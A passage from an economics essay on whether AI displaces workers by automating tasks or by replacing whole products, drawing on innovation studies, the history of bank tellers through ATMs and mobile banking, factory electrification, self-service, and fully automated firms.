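A firm might shrink its staff by a quarter mainly by hiring fewer people, which would hardly hurt its existing workers. To find out what happens to those workers, researchers have to follow individuals, including those who leave. Green and colleagues did this with US earnings records for 780,000 people aged 25 to 55 who had worked at listed companies.

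They valued each patent by how much the owner's share price moved when the patent was granted. For every company, they added up the value of its own patents and, separately, the value of patents owned by other companies in its industry, both relative to the companies' assets. The table shows what happened over the five years after a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

| Outcome | Employer innovates | Competitors innovate |
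|---|---|---|
| Company's profits | +5.6% | −4.1% |
| Company's employment | +2.9% | −2.7% |
| Company's total wage bill | +4.9% | −3.4% |
| Earnings of people already employed there | +0.8 points | −1.2 points |

If competitors' inventions reduce a company's profits by 10%, its workers can expect to earn about 2.9% less, but if the company's own inventions raise profits by 10%, they can expect to earn only about 1.4% more. The passthrough, which is the change in earnings divided by the change in profits, is therefore about 0.29 when competitors innovate and 0.14 when the employer does. The losses also last longer. Ten years after competitors innovated, workers' earnings were still 1.2% lower, while the gain from their own employer's innovation had shrunk to 0.6%.

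Hiring explains much of the asymmetry. When a company grows, part of the additional pay goes to new hires, but when it shrinks, the lost jobs and pay all come from people who already work there. Average pay at companies whose competitors innovated barely changed, so a study of company averages alone would have missed most of the damage. The losses fell largely on people who lost their jobs and then earned less elsewhere.

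Among those workers, competitors' innovation lowered earnings growth by 0.8 points for the typical worker and by 2.2 points for those whose earnings did worst (the 5th percentile). The chance of an involuntary exit within five years rose by 0.81 percentage points. The records don't include reasons for leaving, so the researchers counted an exit as involuntary when someone changed employers and had earnings growth in the lowest fifth. This probably misclassifies some people who chose a lower-paid job.

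The losses were much larger for high earners. Competitors' innovation reduced earnings growth by 4 percentage points among the best-paid 5% of workers in an industry, compared with 1.2 points for workers on average. It also raised high earners' chance of an involuntary exit by 1.87 points, compared with 0.70 points for lower-paid workers.

Green and colleagues explain this by the match between people and products. In their model, a worker is better at some jobs than at others and takes the best one available. High earners have usually found an exceptionally good match, often because their skills suit a particular product. Suppose a specialist earns $200,000 and could get $120,000 in her next-best job, while a clerk earns $40,000 and could get $38,000. If their employer's product fails and both have to move, the specialist loses 40% of her pay and the clerk loses 5%.

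A comparison of radical and incremental patents supports the idea that workers' skills are partly specific to the product they work on. A patent counted as radical if it was very different from the company's patents over the previous five years, and as incremental otherwise. Radical patents raised the company's profits by 9.3% and incremental ones by 3.9%, but top workers' pay rose slightly less after radical patents (2.3 points) than after incremental ones (2.8 points). Workers who knew the existing product apparently gained less when the company's growth came from something else.

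These estimates come closer to measuring product replacement than those in the task studies, but they don't isolate it. A competitor's patent may cover a cheaper way of making the same product, so the 0.29 includes some people who lost work because a rival automated. The main measure also defines competitors as firms in the same industry. The results were similar when the researchers identified competitors by comparing product descriptions, but both methods would probably have missed a software company that competed with a tutoring company but didn't yet describe itself as being in education. The losses from replacement by a firm outside the industry could be larger or smaller than these figures.

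### The jobs that new products create

Studies of displaced firms largely leave out the jobs involved in making the better product. The most useful evidence on those jobs comes from *Does innovation stimulate employment?* (Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues, 2014), which covers about 20,000 companies in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2000. The companies reported in government surveys whether they had introduced new products or new production processes, and how much of their sales came from products launched during those years.

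This allowed the researchers to break down each company's employment growth. In simplified form, their equation is

l = α₀ + α₁d + g₁ + βg₂

Here l is employment growth, g₁ is the growth in sales of old products, and g₂ is sales of new products as a percentage of the company's original total sales. α₀ is the change in employment due to general productivity gains in making the old products, and is normally negative. d is 1 for companies that introduced a new process but no new product, so α₁ measures the additional labor that new processes save. β is the ratio of the labor needed for a given amount of new-product sales to the labor needed for the same amount of old-product sales. If β is 1, customers can switch from the old product to the new one without reducing the amount of work.

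A simple regression put β below 1, which would mean that new products needed less labor than old ones. But the surveys didn't record the prices of new products, which pushes the estimate down. Harrison and colleagues corrected for this by predicting new-product sales from whether companies said innovation had widened their product range. After the correction, β was very close to 1 in all four countries, ranging from 0.97 to 1.01 in one set of estimates for manufacturing.

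The table shows how much each source contributed to employment growth in manufacturing over the period, in percentage points.

| Source | France | Germany | Spain | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General productivity gains on old products | −1.9 | −7.5 | −5.7 | −6.8 |
| New processes alone | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sales growth at firms with no new products | +4.8 | +6.0 | +12.2 | +9.0 |
| Sales growth at firms with new products | +5.5 | +8.0 | +7.4 | +4.8 |
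| Total employment growth | +8.3 | +5.9 | +14.2 | +6.6 |

New production processes had little effect on the totals, partly because only about a tenth of manufacturers introduced a new process without a new product. Companies with new products contributed more than half of the growth in France and Spain, and more than all of it in Germany, where the other sources added up to a loss. Results for services were broadly similar.

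The figure in the fourth row is already net of the sales that a company's new products took from its own old ones. At German manufacturers with new products, sales of old products fell by 17%, while the new products added sales worth 34.5% of the original total. Employment at these companies grew by 8.9%. Customers were replacing old products with new ones from the same company, which could move workers from the old line to the new one. Whether their own employer makes the replacement may matter more to workers than whether a product is replaced at all.

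Some of the new jobs may have come at the expense of other companies. The surveys couldn't show directly which sales a company had taken from rivals, so Harrison and colleagues calculated limits. If new products brought no additional spending into the market, innovators' extra growth must have come from competitors. On that assumption, business taken from competitors accounted for 20–30% of the net jobs created by manufacturers with new products, and the researchers put the maximum at a third. If new products did attract additional spending, these manufacturers could have taken almost no business from competitors, and market growth could account for 30–40% of the new jobs. The researchers had no reliable way to choose between these assumptions.

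These results conflict less with the American ones than they first seem to, because total employment can rise even if a third of the new jobs are taken from competitors and the workers who lose them suffer badly. The European study counts jobs at companies and doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether people who lost work at one company found it at another.

Two features of the data may make product innovation look safer than it is. First, the sample includes only companies that survived the whole period, so it leaves out the sudden job losses when companies close. It also leaves out jobs at startups, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. Second, the data cover 1998–2000, a boom in which companies that lost some customers could often find others. Bettina Peters, one of the researchers, later studied Germany in the recession of 2000–2002 and found smaller effects,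 though new products still accounted for much of the employment growth.

A more serious problem for applying the findings to AI is that most of the new products were modest improvements. The researchers say they were probably not dealing with "drastic" innovations, which can change the structure of a market. An improved washing machine takes about as many people to build as the one before it. Software that replaces a service may need far fewer people per customer, which would put β well below 1. If β were 0.2, sales of the new product would have to reach five times the sales they replaced to support as many jobs. If the new product is also much cheaper, its makers would need even more customers to reach that level of sales.

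## Bank tellers, the cash machine and the phone

American bank tellers have faced both task automation and the replacement of a whole product. Cash machines (ATMs) began taking over part of their work in the 1970s, but the number of tellers held up for more than thirty years, then fell sharply once customers could bank by phone. Economists long cited tellers as evidence that automation need not destroy jobs, and Oks now cites them as evidence that something other than automation destroys jobs.

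### More machines and more tellers

Chemical Bank was the first US bank to install a cash machine, at a Long Island branch in 1969, according to the Conversable Economist blog. Another economics blog, econlife (2015), reports that between 1985 and 2002 the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Many people assumed that the number of tellers had fallen. In 2011, President Barack Obama cited the cash machine as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with far fewer workers.

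Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons why tellers kept their jobs. One is that the machines made branches cheaper to run. A branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to gain market share, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

The other reason is that the tasks machines couldn't do became more valuable. Tellers handled less cash and did more "relationship banking", getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) connects this rise in value to Kremer's O-ring theory. Autor cautions that teller employment rose only from 500,000 to about 550,000 between 1980 and 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. Those who could count money but couldn't build relationships were unlikely to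 do well at a modern bank.

The evidence for relationship banking is weaker than the evidence for new branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes a teller's work mainly as handling cash, checks and account questions, though it adds that tellers "may recommend" products and refer interested customers to a colleague. Tellers' average pay rose 19%, from $10.30 an hour in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* to $12.27 in the 2011 edition. Consumer prices rose about as much, so any large increase in tellers' value from selling didn't show up in their pay.

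Steady employment can also hide an effect of the machines. The United States had just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 (Lewis, 2026, *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*). Together with Autor's figures, this implies that teller jobs grew by about two-thirds in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare, and by a tenth over the next thirty years. The two sources may count tellers differently, and growth could have slowed for other reasons. But the machines may well have kept banks from hiring many tellers they would otherwise have needed.

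### Where the arithmetic falls short

Bessen's two figures imply that urban branches employed fewer tellers overall. For every 100 tellers in those branches in 1988, the reduction from 20 tellers per branch to 13 would leave 65, and 43% more branches would bring the number back to 93. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen giving the starting figure as 21. With 21 tellers and branch growth rounded to 40%, the result is 87. The implied loss is therefore between 7% and 13%, while the national total rose by about 5% over roughly the same period.

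Teller employment must have risen elsewhere, most likely in small towns or at credit unions. If urban bank branches employed 80 of every 100 tellers at the start, the number employed elsewhere would have had to grow from 20 to about 26 for the total to stay the same. That is possible, but neither Bessen nor Autor gives figures for tellers outside the cities.

The number of tellers per branch is also hard to reconcile with the national totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 552,860 tellers in May 2004, enough for about 42,500 branches at 13 tellers each. But *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024) reports 90,783 bank branches at the peak in 2009, and the number can hardly have doubled in five years when the number of urban branches had taken sixteen years to grow by 43%. A typical branch must have had far fewer than 13 tellers. Bessen's figures may describe unusually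 large branches or count everyone who worked in a branch. Staff per branch probably did fall by about a third, but multiplying that fall by the growth in branches gives only a rough idea of how the number of tellers changed.

In the 1980s and 1990s, many states relaxed their limits on where banks could open branches, which gave banks a reason besides cheaper operation to open more. Autor mentions this deregulation in passing. Bessen's article leaves it out, though in remarks quoted by the Acton Institute he says banks wanted more branches partly because of it. Specialists in banking give it more weight. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, call it the main driver of the industry's restructuring in earlier periods. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, they describe nearly half a century of growth in branches before the recent decline.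 That growth must have begun around the early 1960s, before the first cash machine.

None of these researchers separates the effect of deregulation from that of cheaper branches. In the example, new branches restored 28 of the 35 jobs lost to smaller staffs. If half of those branches would have opened anyway because of state deregulation, then the savings from cash machines restored only 14 jobs and deregulation restored the other 14.

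### The phone and the empty branch

Oks's argument begins where Bessen's account stops. A cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks, but customers still went to a branch for the rest, so a cheaper branch was worth opening. Mobile banking removed the reason to go. Once customers can check a balance, move money and deposit a check from home, a branch has less to offer them, however cheaply it runs. The teller's remaining skills lose value too, because it is hard to build a relationship with somebody who never comes in. For Oks, this was the paradigm replacement that cost tellers their jobs. (Some would call mobile banking automation by another name, since customers often keep the same bank and the same account.)

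The share of bank customers who said that branches were their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, according to *Vanguard Chief Economist* (Schickling, 2026), an article by the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard. But nearly two-thirds of customers already mainly banked in other ways in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, when banks employed more tellers than ever. People who mainly use a machine or an app still visit a branch occasionally, so the number of tellers needn't closely follow the share of customers who mainly use branches.

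Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. Other writers put the 2010 total at 550,000 to 600,000, mostly because their counts include part-time tellers. Oks's numbers match FRED's *Employed full time*, a series that comes from a government survey of households and excludes part-time workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys employers, who report both full-time and part-time tellers.

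| Year | Full-time tellers (household survey) | All tellers (employer survey and official projections) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 342,000 | 608,000 |
| 2010 | 332,000 | 560,000 |
| 2020 | 225,000 | 424,000 |
| 2022 | 164,000 | 352,000 |
| 2025 | 183,000 | 339,000 |

Between 2010 and 2022, the number of full-time tellers fell by 51% and the total number of tellers by 37%. Banks may have cut full-time jobs more than part-time ones, but some of the gap is probably noise. In the household survey, the number of full-time tellers rose from 209,000 in 2017 to 240,000 in 2018, which is hard to believe in the middle of a long decline. The total is therefore the better measure of how many jobs disappeared.

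The timing only partly fits Oks's account. The highest count is 607,960 tellers, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*. By May 2011, the count had fallen 10%, after a financial crisis and before most people could have made a habit of banking by phone. Nearly half of the fall in Oks's figures came after 2019, when the pandemic kept people away from branches. The decline has also slowed since his series ended. Between 2022 and 2025, the total fell only about 4%, and the number of full-time tellers rose.

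Forecasters underestimated the technology's effect even though they knew about it. In its projections for 2010 to 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that customers could now handle many transactions online or by phone, which would reduce demand for tellers. It still expected teller employment to rise by 1%, to 567,300. In May 2020, the Bureau counted 423,570 tellers, a quarter fewer than it had projected.

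### Did phones close the branches?

Branch closures account for only part of the lost jobs. The number of bank branches fell by 12% between 2009 and 2020, Keil and Ongena report. If the remaining branches had kept all their tellers, a 12% cut would have removed about 67,000 of the 136,000 teller jobs lost between 2010 and 2020. The other half of the loss came from smaller staffs at the branches that stayed open. (This is a rough split, because the count of branches leaves out credit unions.)

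Either channel could explain smaller staffs, since a branch needs fewer tellers if it has fewer visitors or better machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that teller employment will fall by another 13% between 2025 and 2035, partly because more people will bank online and partly because of new equipment. This equipment includes video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several branches and machines that can issue debit cards.

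Testing whether mobile banking caused the branch closures requires places that got it at different times for reasons unrelated to their banks. *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) uses the gradual spread across the United States of 3G, the mobile network that made banking by phone practical. It compares how the number of branches changed in counties that got 3G at different times. Because phone companies may have gone first to places where banks were changing anyway, the paper also uses differences in how often lightning strikes. Frequent strikes make networks more expensive to maintain, which slowed construction in stormy areas, and lightning has no other obvious effect on bank branches.

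Full 3G coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.4%. The reduction was more than twice as large in counties with younger populations. Banks with the fewest branches per million dollars of deposits before 3G cut their branch numbers by 4%, while the others cut much less. The number of banks serving the average area rose by 2.7%, because some could now reach customers there without a branch.

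Jiang and colleagues also estimated that young customers' perception of the quality of digital services improved by 59% for loans and 20% for deposits, while banks' cost of providing an additional loan or deposit fell by less than 1%. The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on a model, but the pattern is what we would expect from product replacement. If banks had closed branches mainly because machines made the branches' work cheaper, costs should have fallen more.

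The 1.4% estimate is small next to the national decline of 12%, but it probably understates the effect of phones, because comparing counties misses anything that happens in all of them at once. If a national bank launches an app and closes branches everywhere, counties with and without 3G both lose branches and the comparison shows no difference. The study also covers an early and fairly slow network.

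Brazil's experience with the faster 4G network suggests a larger effect. *The impact of information and communication technologies on banks, credit, and savings* (Alves, 2024) found that the number of private bank branches fell by an average of 11% within five years of the network's arrival, relative to municipalities without it. Government-owned banks kept their branches open, even though deposits and loans there fell sharply. Private banks were unwilling to pay for branches that few people used, but an employer that is willing can delay job losses after customers leave.

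Keil and Ongena are more skeptical about phones. They studied branches across 3,143 US counties over 26 years and compared technology with bank mergers and financial weakness as explanations for closures. They measured technology partly by how often banks mentioned it in their annual reports. A branch was 29% more likely to close if its bank ranked near the top of this measure rather than near the bottom, and 30% more likely when banks were ranked by bad loans instead. Branches of banks that had recently merged were 21% more likely to close than others, and about three times as likely when the merging banks' networks overlapped.

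Keil and Ongena also found that branch closures were more closely linked to technology for processing information inside the bank than to technology for customers. Banks that wrote more about customer technology in their annual reports were more likely to open branches. This counts against Oks, since using software to assess borrowers is much closer to automating tasks than to replacing a product. But Keil and Ongena warn that they can't establish cause and effect. Annual reports are also a poor record of what customers do, since someone can stop visiting a branch whether or not the bank writes about its app.

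Narayanan and colleagues deal with that problem by comparing branches of the same bank in the same year, so differences in technology between banks don't affect the comparison. Banks were more likely to close branches where residents were well educated and owned stocks. Such people tend to take up digital banking earlier, and mobile phone location data showed that they also visited branches less often. A bank makes money on deposits by paying less than the market rate of interest, and customers who can compare rates and move their savings on a phone won't accept such a low rate for long. A branch near them therefore brings in less, even before they stop visiting.

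This research also makes mergers look less like a rival explanation for branch closures. Before 2010, mergers sharply reduced the number of banks but not the number of branches, because large banks bought small ones to reach new places. Since then, both have fallen. The spread of digital banking is a plausible reason that a second branch in the same neighborhood became less worth keeping. Mergers may largely determine which branches close and when, while phones help explain why banks no longer replace the closed branches.

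Low interest rates probably also contributed. When market rates are close to zero, as they were for years after the financial crisis, banks can't pay depositors much less than the market rate, so a branch that collects deposits is worth less. But low rates can't be the only cause, because Narayanan and colleagues estimate that deposits were worth less to banks in 2022–2024 than in 2016–2019, although market rates rose much higher in the later period.

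The law made mobile banking possible but did not determine when it would take off. Schickling points to a federal act of 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink signatures, so customers could complete paperwork without visiting a branch. The number of branches still grew for about another decade. The pandemic more suddenly pushed people to try digital services, and branch closures accelerated, particularly at large banks. This was still product replacement, but it might have taken years longer without the pandemic.

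These studies support a weaker claim than the one in Oks's title. Phones caused some branches to close, mainly by giving customers an alternative they preferred. The number of teller jobs lost because of phones is unknown. None of the studies measures teller employment directly, and part of the decline would probably have happened without smartphones. Branch closures began much earlier in some other countries than in the United States, as Keil and Ongena note, so banks evidently had other reasons to close branches.

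### Is AI in its "ATM phase"?

Schickling thinks today's language models may resemble the cash machines of the 1980s, since they automate some tasks, help with many more and leave the structure of work largely as it was. He argues that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally kept pace with employment elsewhere, and that layoffs remain low. He thinks a larger disruption would require a change closer to mobile banking, with companies reorganizing their processes and how they deal with customers. He concludes that AI is still nearer to the "ATM phase" and that fears of widespread job loss are probably overblown.

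The comparison is useful but less reassuring than Schickling suggests. Teller employment looked healthy throughout the ATM phase and reached its highest recorded level just before the decline, so the figures in 2007 gave no reason to worry. Good employment data today are therefore weak evidence about what happens once customers have an alternative.

AI also does not have to go through the phases in order. The cash machine and the smartphone were separate inventions, and the iPhone came nearly four decades after the first American cash machine. But the same language model can help a tutor write lesson notes and can also answer the pupil's questions at home, so both channels could operate at once.

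Drawing a general rule from tellers is also risky, because writers chose them for being surprising. Switchboard operators, whose jobs disappeared through automation alone, would have suggested a different rule. Autor warned in 2015 that the tellers' experience "should not be taken as paradigmatic", but the reassuring version remained popular. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) presented tellers as workers whose jobs had survived automation. By then, the number of full-time tellers had fallen by more than a quarter since 2010, so whether the example supports optimism or alarm depends on the year in which the account ends.

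The history of bank tellers shows that a job can survive for decades after a machine takes over its most familiar task, but that this doesn't guarantee it will survive the next technology. It can't show that product replacement is generally more destructive than automation, because the two technologies arrived in different conditions. Cash machines spread while deregulation was encouraging banks to open branches, whereas phones spread while banks were closing them amid mergers, low interest rates and eventually a pandemic. If cash machines had instead arrived in the 2010s and reduced each branch from 20 tellers to 13, with no new branches to make up for it, automation would have eliminated 35% of teller jobs, almost the same share as was actually lost between 2010 and 2022.

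## Redesigned production and self-service: cases between the two channels

Mobile banking fits neither channel neatly, because customers usually kept their bank but did part of the teller's work themselves. Other changes are just as hard to classify. Managers may reorganize a factory around a new machine, a household may start doing its own laundry, and a sensor may prevent a breakdown that a repairer would have fixed. If too many cases are like these, the distinction may not be worth keeping.

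### Replacing a system instead of a worker

Timothy Bresnahan, an economist at Stanford, thinks the task is the wrong unit for studying technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), he observes that companies were already using AI on a large scale in two ways. Matching engines pair consumers with products, as when Facebook chooses which advertisement to show someone. User interfaces make computers easier to use, for instance by letting people talk to them. These uses involved hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and Bresnahan finds that they replaced no human work at the level of the task, since Facebook, for example, had never employed people to pick advertisements for each user.

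People can still lose work to such a system as a whole. An online shop's recommendation engine does none of a shop assistant's tasks, but if the online shop, which has no shop assistants, takes customers from ordinary shops, the assistants there lose work. Bresnahan calls this system-level substitution. He thinks the nature of the output drives it at least as much as cost does, so customers may switch because the online shop has more choice or never closes. When they switch for such reasons, system-level substitution is the same thing as product replacement.

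Bresnahan and Yin (2017), in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, make a similar argument about earlier computer systems. One of their examples is Uber, which left the driving to people but changed how drivers and passengers find each other and had them rate each other. Another is billing at large firms, where software took over the clerks' work of looking up balances in a paper register and writing out bills. The clerks were few and fairly low-paid, so the savings on their wages were modest. The larger gain came later, when managers could use the billing records to make better decisions. Bresnahan and Yin conclude that innovations rarely just substitute computers for labor in particular tasks.

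That conclusion now looks too strong. Hampole and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2023, firms reduced their demand for skills in the tasks their AI tools performed. Both findings could be true if a few very large matching engines earned most of the money while many smaller tools took over tasks.

Even when a machine replaces a worker, its cost is sometimes a poor guide to why it was adopted. In *The Machines Are Not So Easy to Ride*, Bright Simons (2019) reports that video tollbooths had become more expensive than staffed ones because they needed links to police databases and other systems. Their operators also wanted less fraud and smoother traffic, which a comparison of the machine's cost with the toll collector's wage would have left out.

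### What electric motors did for factories

The best-known case of system redesign, in which a firm reorganizes its whole way of producing something, is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in papers from 1989 and 1990, and the economics writer Noah Smith retells it in *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft. Every machine drew its power from that shaft, so the shaft's position determined where the machines stood.

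The first factory owners to try electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. They saved little or nothing, because burning coal to turn a shaft wastes less energy than burning coal to make electricity that turns the same shaft. By 1900, almost twenty years after Thomas Edison built his first generating stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

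Factories benefited from electricity once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run only the ones they needed, and put up lighter, cheaper buildings. They did not learn to do this widely until the 1920s.

A hypothetical factory illustrates how this can affect employment. It makes 1,000 units a week with 100 workers: 80 run machines, 15 carry materials between the machines, and 5 tend the engine and the shaft.

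| | Workers | Units per week | Workers per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine and shaft | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| One large motor, same shaft | 98 | 1,000 | 98 |
| A motor on each machine, new layout | 87 | 1,300 | 67 |

Changing the engine eliminates two stoker jobs. The new layout needs 6 carriers instead of 15, and one electrician instead of five people for the engine and shaft. The 80 machine operators also produce 30% more because they spend less time waiting for materials. If the factory can't sell more than 1,000 units, it now needs only 67 workers, and many of those who leave will be machine operators, even though no machine has taken over any of their tasks. The task of oiling the shaft wasn't automated either; it disappeared because the new factory has no shaft.

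In the employment identity, redesign works like task automation because it lowers the number of workers per unit while customers keep buying the same product. But someone who listed in advance the factory tasks an electric motor could do would have found very few. Smith adds that the new factories created work in operating new machine tools, controlling quality and planning production, which such a list would also have missed.

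Redesign tends to be slow because each company has to invent its own version. At a panel in August 2024, published in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan described the use of AI in American business as "extremely deep and extremely narrow". A couple of dozen companies had stunning applications, and about 6% had an AI application that their management had heard of. Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board, said that a company can copy a competitor's technology almost for free but has to collect its own data from scratch. She also said that applications that don't depend on private data could spread very fast. A general-purpose chatbot fits that description much better than a matching engine does, so the slow spread of earlier systems may be a poor guide to how fast chatbots will spread.

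AI adoption is also slower when tasks depend on one another. *Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) is a theoretical analysis in which relying on AI predictions makes an organization's decisions vary more. For example, a tutoring company that could predict next week's cancellations would want a different timetable every week, but the prediction would be of little use unless its tutors, rooms and payroll could change as often. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) similarly expects that AI will need further innovations before it is a general-purpose technology across most of the economy.

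### When customers do the work themselves

In *AI automation anxiety*, a June 2026 column for the Financial Times, Frey predicts that AI will "usher in a self-service economy". He thinks we should ask whether customers can do without a worker's job, rather than the usual question of whether a machine can do it. One of his examples, according to a summary on the website AI Directory, is a homeowner who asks a chatbot why the boiler is losing pressure instead of calling an engineer.

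The customer's decision comes down to a comparison. Suppose a professional charges p, a tool costs c, the work would take the customer h hours, and the customer values an hour at w. Doing it yourself is cheaper when

c + wh < p

Suppose an accountant charges $300 for a tax return, and a client who values her time at $30 an hour would need 12 hours to do it herself. Those hours are worth $360 to her, so she hires the accountant. If a $20 AI subscription cuts the work to four hours, the total cost of doing it herself falls to $140, and she no longer needs the accountant. A client whose time is worth $100 an hour would still save money by paying the accountant. The accountant therefore loses clients who value their time at less than $70 an hour and keeps those who value it at more. To win back the clients she lost, she would have to charge less than the price of the subscription plus the value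 they place on four hours of their time.

If the accountant needed three hours for the return, the AI has replaced three hours of paid work with four hours of unpaid work, so it hasn't saved any labor overall. Official figures show a saving because they don't count the client's four hours. Frey argues that this is why digital technology can raise measured productivity and profits while people feel overburdened.

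The client's own comparison may also be wrong in ways that favor self-service. Frey mentions "opportunity cost neglect", the tendency to overlook what we give up when we spend time instead of money. A client who places no value on her evenings would drop the accountant even if the return took her the full 12 hours. She may also be unaware of a deduction that an accountant might point out. If that deduction were worth $200, doing the return herself would really cost $340.

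Washing machines reduced housework less than one might expect, because housewives began washing more often and to a higher standard, as the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan documented in work cited by Frey. Families changed children's clothes daily instead of weekly, and men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt needed washing. Elastic demand can preserve employment only if people still pay someone for the additional work. When cloth became cheap, people bought more of it, which kept weavers employed. People also washed more when washing became easier, but they did it themselves, so the additional washing created no paid jobs for laundresses.

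Frey's evidence that AI is having this effect is suggestive. Roughly one in four Americans used AI to help file their taxes, nearly three-quarters of the messages in a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations were unrelated to work, and by January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. But these figures don't measure lost sales, and many of these people might never have hired a professional. One family used the chatbot Claude to cut a hospital bill from $195,000 to under $33,000, and Frey says they may not otherwise have had access to an accountant. His own attempt to trap a rat with ChatGPT's help instead of hiring an exterminator failed.

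Critics also dispute whether self-service is a burden. MPT Solutions' *What Looks Like Busywork Is Mostly Rent*, a consultant's reply to Frey, argues that people could always file their own taxes and book their own travel, and that they paid intermediaries mainly because doing it themselves was inconvenient. On this view, AI gives customers back control over their own affairs. That may well be right, but the intermediary loses the fee whether or not self-service is a burden to the customer.

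Self-service has a firmer limit in restaurants. Diners have been able to order from a tablet or phone for years, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, close to the historical peak, according to *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. Olive Garden provides tablets for ordering and paying but still sends a waiter to greet each table. Customers evidently want waiters to do more than carry orders to the kitchen. The same might be true of some tutors and doctors, but is probably less true of tax preparers.

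Self-service shifts work to unpaid customers, but only some forms of it threaten the whole business. When a supermarket installs self-checkout, the employer makes the decision, the shop stays open and its other staff keep their jobs. A household's purchase of a washing machine threatens the laundry business itself, and neither the laundress nor a company that employed her would have any say in it.

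### When the need itself shrinks

A technology can also reduce how often people need a service. Suppose a town has 10,000 boiler breakdowns a year and each repairer can fix 500, so there is work for 20 repairers. Households then install sensors whose early warnings prevent 60% of the breakdowns. The remaining 4,000 repairs support eight jobs. If each prevented breakdown still requires a service visit that takes a quarter as long as a repair, the 6,000 visits support three more jobs, for a total of 11.

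In the employment identity, preventing breakdowns reduces units sold, as product replacement does. AI that can recognize an odd pattern in a boiler's water pressure is enough to do this, and it might take far less time to develop than AI that can repair the boiler. It is also harder for workers to win back these sales by cutting prices. A tutor might regain some pupils by charging less, but cheaper repairs don't lead to more breakdowns.

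Prevention doesn't always reduce employment as much as it reduces incidents. A town pays firefighters largely to be ready, so it needs roughly the same crew on duty whether the alarm rings twice a day or twice a week. Better fire prevention might therefore halve the number of fires before the town closed a station. Repairers who earn a fee for each visit, by contrast, lose income as soon as visits decline.

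These cases also expose a gap in a common way of sorting workers. In this scheme, which Simons credits to Autor and his co-authors, technology complements highly skilled workers by making them more productive, substitutes for workers in the middle who do routine tasks, and bypasses low-paid workers such as waiters and janitors, whose tasks it leaves alone. Simons objects that most workplace technology isn't meant to replace anyone, so automation is the wrong basis for such a scheme.

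"Bypass" would also suit product replacement, since customers go around the worker to get what they need, but the two meanings have opposite implications. A janitor at a tutoring company is bypassed in Simons's sense because no machine can do her work, so her job may look safe. But if the pupils bypass her in the other sense by switching to a chatbot, and the company closes its premises, she loses her job.

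### An AI worker or an automated firm

Smith reports that engineers and founders increasingly define artificial general intelligence as a system that can replace most white-collar workers one for one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described a different possibility, a firm with no human employees. He argues that people overlook the advantages AI workers would have simply because they are digital. Such a firm could copy its best AI engineer or manager, with all their knowledge, as many times as its computing budget allowed. The copies could also share what they learned far more easily than people can.

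An AI that takes over an existing job would use few of these advantages. Suppose a tutoring company gives its scheduler's job to an AI. The AI still has to match pupils with tutors, deal with illness and chase people who don't reply, because the company still uses human tutors. A company that offers only an AI tutor doesn't need scheduling, because the tutor is always available and can teach any number of pupils at once.

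A machine that imitates a worker can also threaten that worker less than a product that meets the same demand in another way. The player piano, invented in 1895, did almost exactly what a pianist does, but EIG notes that hotels and bars still hire pianists while hardly anyone uses a player piano. Live musicians faced much greater competition from recordings, which let people listen to music without a live performance.

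Smith argues from the history of electricity that swapping AI for employees will disappoint, and that large gains will come only after companies reorganize around AI. The comparison is better evidence about productivity than about jobs. The first factory motors replaced a steam engine that did the same work at a similar cost, so there was little to save. But a company that replaces a $60,000 employee with a $10,000 AI saves $50,000 a year without reorganizing. Smith also reports the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will become good enough for direct replacement to work across the board. If Amodei is right, many people could lose their jobs before anyone builds a fully automated firm.

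In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI will come to improve itself, but argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He still expects future jobs to be radically different. Patel and Narayanan disagree more about how quickly firms and customers can reorganize around AI than about what it will be able to do.

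Even a fully automated firm can displace labor through either channel, depending on what it sells. If it sells accounting reports that clients can't tell from those of human accountants, it has automated the tasks and undercut its rivals. It has replaced the product if it instead sells a program that keeps a small business's books continuously, so that nobody orders a report anymore.

### Could a wider task model cover all of this?

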